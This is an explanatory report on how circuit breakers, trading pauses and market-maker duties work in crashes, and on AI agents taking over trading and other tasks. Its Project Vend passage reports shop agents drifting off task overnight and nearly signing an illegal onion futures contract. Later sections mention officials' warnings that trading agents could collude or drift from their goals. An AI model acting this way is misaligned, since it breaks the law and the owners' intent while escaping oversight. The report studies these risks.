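The band follows the average, so it stops sudden falls but not steady ones. When a price falls at a constant rate, its five-minute average equals the price of two and a half minutes ago. The price is 5 per cent below that average only if it is falling by about 2 per cent a minute. A share that lost 1 per cent a minute for 20 minutes would fall 18 per cent without triggering a pause. On 6 May the E-mini fell by less than 0.4 per cent a minute on average until the final second, so a band of this kind would probably have missed most of the fall, but it would have interrupted the much faster slide in Procter & Gamble shares.

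Market-wide trading halts were introduced after the crash of 1987. They could not have helped on 6 May 2010, because a 10 per cent fall in the Dow did not stop trading after 2:30 p.m. and the fund group's sale began at 2:32. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* sets out the present rules, which measure falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. Trading stops for 15 minutes at a fall of 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, but not after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

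### More than a thousand halts in one day

On Monday 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy led to heavy selling at the US opening. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reports the SEC staff's findings. At 9:30 a.m., SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2 per cent below Friday's close. It was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35 and back above its opening price by 9:40. In the first minutes, trading volume in the largest companies was more than five times normal, while market depth was over 70 per cent lower. In exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, depth was over 90 per cent lower.

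The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 halts that day, all in 327 exchange-traded products. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that funds accounted for about 85 per cent of the halts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Even at 85 per cent, each halted fund stopped trading more than three times on average, so for many funds a five-minute halt did not produce a price that held.

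One reason was how exchanges set the first band of the day. If nobody traded in a fund's opening auction, they centred the band on the midpoint between the opening bid and ask. When buyers are scarce, a fund worth $50 might open with a bid of $30 and an ask of $50. A band of 5 or 10 per cent around the $40 midpoint excludes the fund's value, so trading would pause as the price returned to normal. The exchanges found that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade, according to an SEC document on the price bands. They changed the calculation in July 2016. Xiong (2024), in *Three Essays Sustainable Finance Capital Markets*, found that the change greatly reduced needless pauses, although volatility still rose after the remaining ones.

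Traders had also withdrawn. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' pauses to a surge in volume together with a drop in liquidity supply. Funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. Market makers may have found those funds hard to price because many S&P 500 shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange had not yet opened there. The exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86 per cent by 9:45. The shares were already trading on other exchanges, but those prices may have looked unreliable.

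The slow opening also kept the market-wide halt from triggering. The official index used Friday's closing price for every New York-listed company whose shares had not yet started trading there, so it never fell more than 5.2 per cent, short of the 7 per cent needed for a halt. A 15-minute halt might not have helped anyway, since prices began to recover within ten minutes without one.

### Whether pauses bring orders back

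Trading is usually rougher after a pause than on an ordinary day, but pauses happen only when trading is already rough. To account for this, *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compares 195 pauses on Nasdaq with 1,755 fast price moves in the same shares before the pauses existed.

They found that pauses do attract orders. Traders used the five minutes to post bids and offers against the direction of the price move, and left them in the book longer than usual. Some began doing this before the pause, but only when the rule was in force, which suggests they were more willing to bid into a falling market if they knew trading would stop before the price fell too far. But for about 30 minutes after trading resumed, volatility was twice as high as it would have been without the pause, and spreads were wider. The published version, *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019),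 also concludes that pauses cause extra volatility instead of calming markets.

The comparison is imperfect because the earlier price moves included some of just over 5 per cent, whereas pauses under the 2010 rule followed moves of at least 10 per cent. Larger shocks could explain part of the extra volatility.

Research on the Tokyo Stock Exchange suggests the opposite. The exchange pauses trading in a share when its price would move by more than a fixed number of yen. A limit of 30 yen, for example, is 3 per cent of a 1,000-yen share but 2 per cent of a 1,500-yen share, so news that lowers both prices by 2.5 per cent pauses trading only in the second. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used such differences to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the news. They studied the 500 largest companies from 2014 to 2021, focusing on the market's opening,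 when most pauses occur.

A pause lowered volatility over the next half-hour by about 31 per cent and narrowed the spread by about 0.08 per cent of the share price. A simple comparison of paused and unpaused shares would have suggested instead that pauses raise volatility. According to the order records, new orders against the price move arrived during the pause at prices good enough to reverse about 14 per cent of the initial move before trading resumed.

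Both results could be right. A Tokyo pause ends as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, typically after three minutes, while a US pause lasts at least five. Kasahara and Yamada also compare shares in a market where everyone knows pauses can happen, so they don't measure how the rule changes behaviour before a pause. Hautsch and Horvath's comparison includes that effect but is more likely to be affected by other market changes between the two periods.

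The Tokyo pauses were less effective for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling. These are the conditions in which pauses would matter most in a crash. Traders also offset less of the overnight falls than of the rises, about 12 per cent against 16 per cent. Some potential buyers use the time a pause gives them to decide not to buy.

### Hurrying to trade before a halt

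An investor who expects trading to stop may sell before it does. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the extra selling pulls the price towards the level that triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a market-wide halt. In the model, volatility rises sharply and trading surges as prices approach the trigger, and the paper's data from actual markets support this prediction. The possibility of a halt also generally lowers prices in the model, according to a summary by MIT Sloan.

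China's market-wide trading halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 may have made the market less stable. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady prices and added to volatility. It also concludes that a lack of liquidity influenced the magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move faster towards a trigger level as they get close to it.

The evidence on short pauses in single shares is less consistent. Hautsch and Horvath found higher volatility in the half-hour before a pause than before similar price moves without the rule. But Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices neared the trigger. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*,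 found mixed results across the research.

The length of the halt may explain some of the disagreement. Traders can sell within minutes after a brief interruption, but may have to wait until the next day after a market-wide halt. An auction after a halt removes the queue to sell in Bernardo and Welch's model of market runs, but people who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it starts.

### How to keep a promise to quote without trading

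Halts give absent traders time to return, whereas a quoting duty is meant to stop some of them from leaving. Before December 2010, a market maker in US shares could meet its duty to quote both buying and selling prices with stub quotes like those of 6 May, because the rule did not limit how far those prices could be from the market. A stub quote cost almost nothing to post and carried little risk, since a market maker that bought a sound company's shares for a cent was unlikely to lose money. Regulators and exchanges ended the practice by requiring market makers to keep their quotes within a set distance of the market.

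A duty can require very little in other ways, too. Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2017), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, describe the duties of designated market makers on the New York Stock Exchange between 2009 and 2013. They had to match the best market-wide bid or offer for at least 10 per cent of the trading day (39 minutes) in heavily traded shares and 15 per cent (about an hour) in others. The rule set no minimum quantity. A market maker could have met it in the quiet hours around lunch and withdrawn throughout the crash of 6 May 2010.

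Even so, the duty seems to do some good. The stricter 15 per cent rule applied to companies with an average trading volume below one million shares a day, and the 10 per cent rule to those above. Bessembinder and colleagues followed 756 companies whose volume crossed that threshold and found narrower spreads and more depth under the stricter rule. In a presentation of the research, Bessembinder also cites earlier studies from Paris, Stockholm, Amsterdam and Oslo, which together found that liquidity improved when exchanges there introduced designated market makers. Those studies are weaker evidence because the companies that got a market maker were not chosen at random.

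Much of the gain came from traders who had no duty to quote. Prices improved for trades away from the New York exchange but not for trades on it, apparently because the designated market makers' bids led others to compete. This is the reverse of contagious exit, since one participant's presence encourages others to offer better prices. But the research measures average effects in ordinary trading, so it can't show whether this competition would continue in a crash. The advisory committee was doubtful, writing that such duties had never worked well in extreme volatility because "the risks were simply too great".

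### An exchange outage as an experiment

At 11:32 a.m. on 8 July 2015, a technical fault stopped all trading on the New York Stock Exchange for 3 hours and 38 minutes. The fault, rather than fear, took its designated market makers out of the market. A fault had also stopped another US exchange that week, where all the market makers were volunteers. In both cases every other exchange stayed open.

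*Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) compares the two outages. Liquidity fell across the whole market when the New York exchange stopped, but did not change when the exchange with voluntary market makers stopped. Losing a place to trade does not explain the difference, because that should have reduced liquidity at least somewhat in both outages.

The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) indicates the rough size of the New York effect by comparing New York-listed and Nasdaq-listed shares between 11:24 and 11:43.

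| Measure | New York-listed shares | Nasdaq-listed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread, as a share of the price | Rose from 0.183% to 0.269% | Rose from 1.17% to 1.19% |
| Change in spread | +47% | +1.7% |
| Average depth at the best prices | Fell from $87,659 to $69,712 | Fell from $38,368 to $37,120 |
| Change in depth | −20% | −3% |

On a $50 share, the New York change would widen a spread of about 9 cents to about 13. The market was more expensive to trade in without its designated market makers, but it didn't collapse. Trading moved to other exchanges, and the day's total volume was normal. In small companies' shares, other traders supplied as much depth as before, though at wider spreads.

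Some of this increase may have been unrelated to the market makers' duties. Bessembinder and colleagues point out that prices for these shares were traditionally set mostly in New York and that some firms keep their computers next to the exchange's, so losing the exchange could have disrupted everyone. Spreads also began to widen shortly before the outage. But Clark-Joseph and colleagues found larger increases in shares where designated market makers had done more of the trading. Together with the evidence on the stricter duty, this makes it likely that the market makers themselves mattered, though how much is uncertain.

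### Stop switches and loss limits at single firms

Firms can also protect themselves, and regulators now require some safeguards. In November 2010 the SEC banned "naked access", in which a broker let customers' programs send orders directly to an exchange without checking them. Brokers must screen for mistaken orders and enforce preset credit and capital limits. These checks can stop a faulty program before it sends a flood of orders to the market, and they work without anyone watching.

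A limit that stops a market-making program takes bids out of the order book, so it affects other participants differently from the freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation, which mostly stopped sellers. On 6 May 2010, each firm's pause made sense for that firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers.

When firms pause separately, it is also harder for them to return. Suppose ten firms have stopped, each willing to hold at most 100 units, and sellers are offering 400 units a minute. The first firm to return alone would reach its limit in 15 seconds. If all ten returned together, they could buy 1,000 units over two and a half minutes, giving buyers who intend to hold more time to appear. A halt across all exchanges helps by stopping the sellers too and giving every firm the same restart time.

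A trading halt works only if firms are ready to return when it ends. According to the advisory committee, many high-frequency programs that shut down on 6 May stayed off until senior staff had reviewed the situation and manually reset them. If that review takes 20 minutes, a market that reopens after five minutes will do so without those firms. The CME's five-second pause succeeded that day without giving anyone time for such a review, but the committee doubted that it would be enough if bad news were driving the fall. It recommended that futures exchanges consider a second, longer pause in case the first attracts no buyers.

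The committee also questioned whether firms should run large selling programs that can trade far below the market price "without a pause for human review". The mutual fund group's program had no price limit, so a rule requiring such a pause could have stopped it partway through the fall. Someone would then have had to be available to approve the rest of the sale.

### Proposals to pay or oblige traders to stay

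The advisory committee made 14 recommendations in February 2011. It endorsed the ban on stub quotes and the rule against naked access, which were already under way. Its main proposals for halts were price bands, a market-wide halt that could be as short as ten minutes and start as late as 3:30 p.m., and a trigger based on the S&P 500. In 2012 the SEC approved price bands and 15-minute market-wide halts triggered by falls in the S&P 500, with a cut-off of 3:25 p.m.

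The committee's other ideas aimed to keep traders in the market before a halt became necessary. One was "peak load" pricing, which works like higher tolls at rush hour. In turbulent periods, exchanges would charge more for taking a waiting order and pay a larger rebate to whoever had posted it. The rebate is a version of the payment that stops market makers from leaving in Aldridge's model. Programs would need to receive the new rates immediately to react to them. The committee accepted that some traders would leave regardless of payment once uncertainty became extreme, but thought the scheme might prevent some markets from reaching that point.

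Some firms trade against small investors' orders on quiet days but sent them to the exchanges on 6 May. The committee suggested that the SEC could require these firms to keep filling a substantial part of those orders when prices are volatile. It also suggested incentives or rules to get high-frequency firms to keep their quotes "reasonably related to the market". Many high-frequency firms were not registered as brokers, so the committee expected to rely mainly on payments. The committee has been inactive since 2014, according to the CFTC, the US futures regulator.

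These measures act on different parts of a crash, and they differ in how much they rely on people at the time.

| Measure | What it interrupts | Main cost | Does it need a person at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band with a short pause | A large order reaching very low bids, and programs reacting to each other's trades | Nobody can trade for several minutes; prices may swing more afterwards | Not to start, but someone or some program has to enter new orders |
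| Market-wide halt | Selling that spreads from one share or market to the next | Owners can't sell, and some may sell sooner to avoid being trapped | Not to start; its purpose is to give people time |
| Duty to quote near the market price | One market maker's exit making others less willing to quote | Market makers risk losses and may want payment or privileges in return | No, a program can comply |
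| Broker's limits on orders | A faulty or oversized program flooding the market | Some legitimate orders may not get through | Only to set the limits beforehand |
| Firm's own stop switch | Growing losses at that firm | Other traders lose its bids | Often, to decide when to restart |
| Higher rebates in turbulent periods (proposed) | Market makers leaving because quoting no longer pays | People who need to trade immediately pay more | No |

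## Surveys and official assessments of how much still depends on people

Trading halts and firms' stop switches leave some decisions to people, such as when to restart a program or whether a low price is a bargain. If firms and investors hand those decisions to AI, fewer people will remain who could leave in a crash or return to end one. There seems to be no public count of the people who still make these decisions. The closest figures are brokers' account totals and surveys in which firms describe their own systems.

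### Small investors' agents

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. According to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for this purpose by 29 September, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The broker has about 29 million users (卜, *睡着觉也能炒股？*), so roughly one in 200 had opened such an account.

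That is about 200 tool uses per account per day, but a tool use can be a request for a price, so the figure doesn't show how many orders the agents sent. The number of accounts also doesn't show how much money the agents control or how many trade without asking. Robinhood released these figures at a product launch, where it had an incentive to present demand as strong.

The new product is an agent built into the broker's own app. By default the customer approves each trade, but can switch this off at any time. Suppose the agent tries to sell during a crash while its owner is asleep. If approval is on, the order waits and the agent has in effect left the market. If approval is off, the agent sells with nobody watching. Approval delays buy orders too, so it can hold back the bids a falling market needs as well as unhelpful sales.

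Robinhood also plans to offer standing instructions called Loops, which an agent could carry out repeatedly overnight. It plans to add weekend trading in some shares too, if regulators agree. Both would add trading at times when owners are less likely to be watching.

Customers can choose models from several companies, but one OpenAI model, Luna, is free until the end of the year, which gives many of them a reason to pick it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents that shared a model often sold together. According to 卜, Robinhood's position is that a hosted agent does not give investment advice and that using one is more like asking the internet or a friend, which would leave the customer as the agent's only supervisor.

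### What financial firms report

The best figures on firms come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Firms had until 31 July to answer, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and the regulators published the results on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that banks, insurers, investment firms and others sent 196 responses, and that 105 firms completed the full version, which included the questions about agents.

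| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

A firm could report several kinds of agent, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Press coverage has concentrated on the 2 per cent, which is a share of firms, not of agents or decisions, so it doesn't mean that people approve the other 98 per cent of what agents do. An agent that acts within predefined rules may need no approval once someone has written the rules. The mutual fund group's selling program of 6 May 2010 would fit that description, if it counted as an AI agent.

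The regulators' previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted uses of AI rather than firms. It found some degree of automated decision-making in 55 per cent of uses and fully autonomous decision-making in 2 per cent. Because the two surveys counted different things, the matching figures of 2 per cent do not show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

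Fewer firms use agents for trading than use them in general. No more than 9 per cent of firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, or expected to within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November relayed by 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

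These answers concern the newer kind of AI. A firm could correctly report that it has no autonomous AI agents even if its older high-frequency programs trade all day without a person's approval. The survey therefore measures how far AI agents have replaced people's judgement (not very far in trading), but not how much trading still involves people.

Other surveys seem to show much more autonomy. The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance reported in June that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be about 58 per cent of all firms, compared with 2 per cent in the regulators' survey. Much of the gap could come from the definition of autonomy. If it includes acting within predefined rules, the nearest figure in the regulators' survey is 46 per cent, which is much closer to 58. A global survey summarised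 by the law firm Burges Salmon found that more than half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21 per cent had gone beyond the pilot stage.

All of these numbers come from firms describing themselves, and firms interested in AI may be more willing to answer. The UK regulators warn against direct comparisons with their earlier surveys because the respondents and the questions changed.

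The UK survey also covered how well firms can supervise their AI systems. Nearly all firms (94 per cent) had policies on AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of respondents said they understood such systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, 凤凰网 reports. Supervisors who don't understand a system in depth can still switch it off, but may struggle to tell whether it is safe to switch back on. A faulty update from one supplier could also stop systems at many firms at once, before anyone at those firms decided to leave the market.

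### What officials expect

Officials' warnings mostly concern what agents might do once firms give them more authority. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Hall warned that trading agents which their human colleagues do not fully understand could collude or make shocks worse. He told firms that their heads of trading would be responsible if that happened. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

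*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was also warning that autonomous agents could threaten liquidity provision. This is the official warning closest to the events of 2010, when trading firms stopped bidding. But it is a forecast, and AI agents have not yet caused a crash that could show how they behave as market makers.

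The committee as a whole reached a similar view that month. It judged that firms still make little use of agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But it thought that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond to a shortage of liquidity. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted. If a million savers' agents each moved money out of a troubled bank within a minute, they could cause a run before the bank's managers had met.

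Arithmetic supports Breeden's doubts about keeping a person in the loop for every action. A Robinhood customer who spent ten seconds checking each of their agent's 200 daily tool uses would need 33 minutes a day. Approving only the orders would take far less time, so the practical question is which actions a person should approve. Breeden suggested that designers might write public policy goals into agents' objectives, and that authorities might need market-wide kill switches for faulty models. She also raised the possibility that agents drift from their original goals, which a person who looks only at single trades could easily miss.

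Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a possible shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In April, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA has since set out what it expects of firms that deploy agents.

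*The Mills Review* from the FCA predicts that by 2030 retail finance will shift from an occasional activity to a continuous one that people delegate. If so, people would make fewer financial decisions even in normal times, and would have less practice at making them when markets came under stress.

### Whether supervisors can take over again

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to deal with whatever the machine can't handle. The operator then gets less practice but has to step in when the situation is hardest. Most measurements of this problem come from outside finance.

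In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored for engine faults. People caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when they had no other task. A supervisor who has other work to do and whose trading program has worked steadily for months is in much the same position as the group that missed most of the faults.

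People also need time to take over from an automated system, even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at motorway speed, without urgency. The drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds, and typically longer if they had been reading. A trading supervisor has a harder task than a driver who can see the road, because the supervisor has to work out whether the prices are real, and even 15 seconds was a long time in the E-mini's crash.

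People may lose skills within months of starting to use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between patients or in workload could explain some of the drop. Judging a falling market is a different skill, which traders rarely practise even without AI because crashes are rare.

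An accident at Knight Capital, a large US market maker, shows how warnings can fail. On 1 August 2012 the firm switched on new trading software that staff had failed to install on one of its eight servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. The faulty server then flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses.

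On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling and could dismiss them all without reading them. The firm's program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, according to the UK regulators' 2024 penalty notices.

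Knight's staff were at work, knew something was wrong and wanted to stop it, but took more than three times as long to do so as the E-mini took to fall in 2010. Regulators investigated both cases because they went badly, so they can't show how often supervisors succeed. Firms could find out by running unannounced drills on a simulated market and timing how long staff take to find a fault, stop the program and restart it safely. No study of this kind appears to have been published.

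### Reasons to expect steadier markets

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 argued that AI could reduce risk by improving how firms manage their positions, adding liquidity and helping regulators monitor trading. It also warned that AI could make markets faster and more volatile under stress.

The argument is strongest for buyers who are absent because they are slow or find the market expensive to watch. An agent that follows prices and news all day would lower the cost that keeps buyers away in Huang and Wang's model. It could also check within seconds whether any news explains a sudden fall, which some buyers apparently could not do in 2010. But if the price data themselves looked wrong, the agent would be no better placed than the trading firms were in 2010.

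Agents may also herd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) gave language models an investment task that earlier researchers had given to finance professionals. Each participant had some private information and could see what others had done. The models relied more on their own information and less on the trend than the professionals had. But when instructed to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when herding was profitable. This suggests that an owner's instructions matter at least as much as the choice between a person and a model.

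An agent can replace a missing buyer only if its owner has given it money and permission to act. Robinhood's agents can spend only what the customer has put in a separate account, and they must wait for a person to approve each purchase unless the customer changes this default.

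## AI agents dealing mainly with each other outside finance

Agents also write software, order stock, run small shops and bargain over goods, and some of them now get most of their help from other agents. In these settings, one agent usually needs work or goods from another, and people may stop supplying either.

### The argument from markets

Researchers have drawn the comparison with 2010 directly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect networks to change as AI agents take over roles that people held. The networks may grow much larger because agents are easy to copy. Agents also act faster than people, and each can deal with many more partners. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine agents that buy data, computing time and hotel rooms from each other on people's behalf. The researchers warn that a crash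 in this agent economy could spread to the human economy, especially if money and goods pass freely between them.

Neither paper spells out how one exit would lead to another. The argument needs four premises:

1. Agents depend on others to take work, risk or goods from them.
2. Those others may leave or stop accepting.
3. Each departure adds to the burden on those who stay, enough to make some of them leave too.
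4. Nobody has to remain.

AI agents may depend on other agents that can leave. An agent planning a conference might hire another to find a venue, which hires a third to compare prices. Any of them could run out of budget or stop responding, and Hammond and colleagues add that one developer's update could accidentally disconnect a vast number of agents at once. Designers decide whether any agent has to remain, and they could require a backup for every contract.

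The premise about burden is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose ten agents share 90 tasks and each can handle 10. If one leaves, the other nine can just handle the load. If a second leaves, the remaining eight would face more than 11 tasks each. If they turn down the extra work, 80 tasks still get done and 10 wait. But if one of them fails under the load and drops all its tasks, the other seven face almost 13 each, and the failures continue until no agents are left. Departures can also make staying more attractive, because the remaining agents may be able to charge more.

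The comparison with 2010 also depends on how one explains that year's crash. *Virtual Agent Economies* says trading programs triggered it, which is a stronger claim than the trading records support. Hammond and colleagues are more careful and say the programs contributed to it.

### A task that nobody will keep

Suppose a hospital pays agent A 100 euros to find overnight cold storage for a pallet of medicines. Only depots run by people can store it, and the cheapest charges 82 euros. After a power cut, the depot managers, worried about their refrigerators, accept nothing for 40 minutes. Agent A looks for ten minutes, then keeps 5 euros and pays agent B the rest to continue the search. B does the same with C, and C with D. Then D hires A, which has no record linking the new request to the old one.

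| Minutes since the start | Agent holding the task | Money left for a depot, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 |
| 10 | B | 95 |
| 20 | C | 90 |
| 30 | D | 85 |
| 40 | A again | 80 |

When the managers return, the offer is 2 euros too low. The agents have signed four contracts and the pallet hasn't moved.

This resembles hot-potato trading because the number of contracts would make the market look busy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) foresees a task being "passed back and forth" between barely qualified agents. It also warns that a single failure could set off enough reassignments to overwhelm a market. The paper proposes rules for future systems and doesn't report any actual cases.

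Each drop in the E-mini's price made the contract a better bargain for the next buyer who meant to hold it, but here each transfer leaves less money for the depot, so passing the task around drives away the people who could end the problem. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making an agent that defaults on a task pay any extra cost of finding a replacement. If D gave up while holding 85 euros and the cheapest depot now charged 90, D would owe the missing 5.

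A task can also change as agents pass it on, whereas a futures contract is the same after every sale. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. A current model would probably lose less, but it could still drop a detail such as "keep between 2 and 8 degrees". The whole task can also be lost if the agent holding it stops running, while a futures contract always has somebody on each side.

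Finally, tasks have no common price. In the E-mini, one trader's sale lowered the price for everyone, but one agent's trouble finding a depot makes another agent's work harder only if both need the same depots.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes waiting periods before an agent can offer a task again, and higher fees for frequent transfers. If B had had to wait half an hour, it would still have had the task when the managers returned, with 95 euros left. The agent would have to pay the fee from its own money, since otherwise the fee would use up the depot's payment even faster. The paper also proposes sending failures in critical, irreversible tasks to a human overseer, or stopping the task. If the overseer has also left, the only option is to stop the task.

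### Shops with agents in charge

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its partner Andon Labs gave an agent called Claudius a small shop to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models and better tools, and added a manager agent called Seymour Cash and another agent to design merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

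People were involved throughout. Anthropic's staff were the customers, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Claudius could not pay suppliers without checking with a person. At night, however, Claudius and its AI manager sometimes exchanged messages until morning, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". According to one message, the session had lasted almost 13 hours. Stricter instructions eventually solved the problem.

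Here too the agents were very active but did little work, though they weren't passing anything on and no customer was waiting. Anthropic noted that the behaviour resembled a tendency it had already described in Claude models. People's absence probably gave the behaviour time to develop but didn't cause it.

The manager was a weak substitute for a human supervisor. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the two agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

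People also caused much of the stress. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5, according to To Vima. At Anthropic, the shop did better partly because staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, so losing its most demanding customers, if anything, helped it.

Andon Labs has since moved on to whole stores and cafés. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent runs each one with help from other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries, and that no person makes the decisions. People have withdrawn only from supervision. The lead agent still had to advertise for a barista, and the agents could not make the coffee themselves if the barista quit during a rush. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doubts that people could do much better than today's agents, but his company has a commercial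 interest in the idea, and neither project compared its shops with similar ones under human managers.

### Marketplaces where agents buy from agents

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, simulated markets without any people, using up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. They ran each experiment five times. A customer agent might have to find a restaurant that served a certain dish and had outdoor seating. It searched a directory, messaged restaurants, received offers and paid for one.

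A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The researchers valued a successful order at twice its average price. If the dish cost 11 dollars on average, an agent that bought it for 10 dollars at a restaurant with the required outdoor seating gained 12 dollars for its customer. If the restaurant had no outdoor seating, the customer lost 10 dollars.

When the directory returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. When it returned a hundred, customers' total gain was lower by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A few departures might therefore do no harm in such a market, or even help. But shortening the list removes the weakest matches first, and a crisis could just as well remove the best ones.

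The agents also favoured the first offer they received, which was 10 to 30 times as likely to win as a later one. A restaurant owner who took ten minutes to reply would lose almost every order to an agent that replied in a second, even with a better meal at a lower price. If newer models behave the same way, people could leave these markets well before any crisis because they no longer earn anything there. Fast programs similarly displaced many of the human oil traders who had kept dealing when prices were volatile. Hammond and colleagues think agents may come to prefer other AI systems for their speed, cost and availability. They mention an online forum where bots meant to liven up the discussion ended up talking to each other and sidelining the people.

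These experiments can't show whether one exit leads to others. The simulated businesses have menus, prices and amenities but no stated limit on orders, so one restaurant's departure can't overload another. The agents also don't learn from earlier purchases. Bansal and colleagues leave unexpected shocks to later work and recommend that people keep control of high-stakes transactions.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents bargained over volunteers' real belongings. Claude first interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then made deals in four parallel chat channels without human involvement, and the volunteers exchanged the goods. The agents could rely on people to honor every deal, which they could not do if those people left in a crisis.

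### The social network that most of its agents left

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a society of more than two million registered agents with no human users. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that the agents are not fully autonomous, because owners write files that set the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. Both descriptions are partly right, since people officially don't post on Moltbook but still supervise their agents, some much more closely than others.

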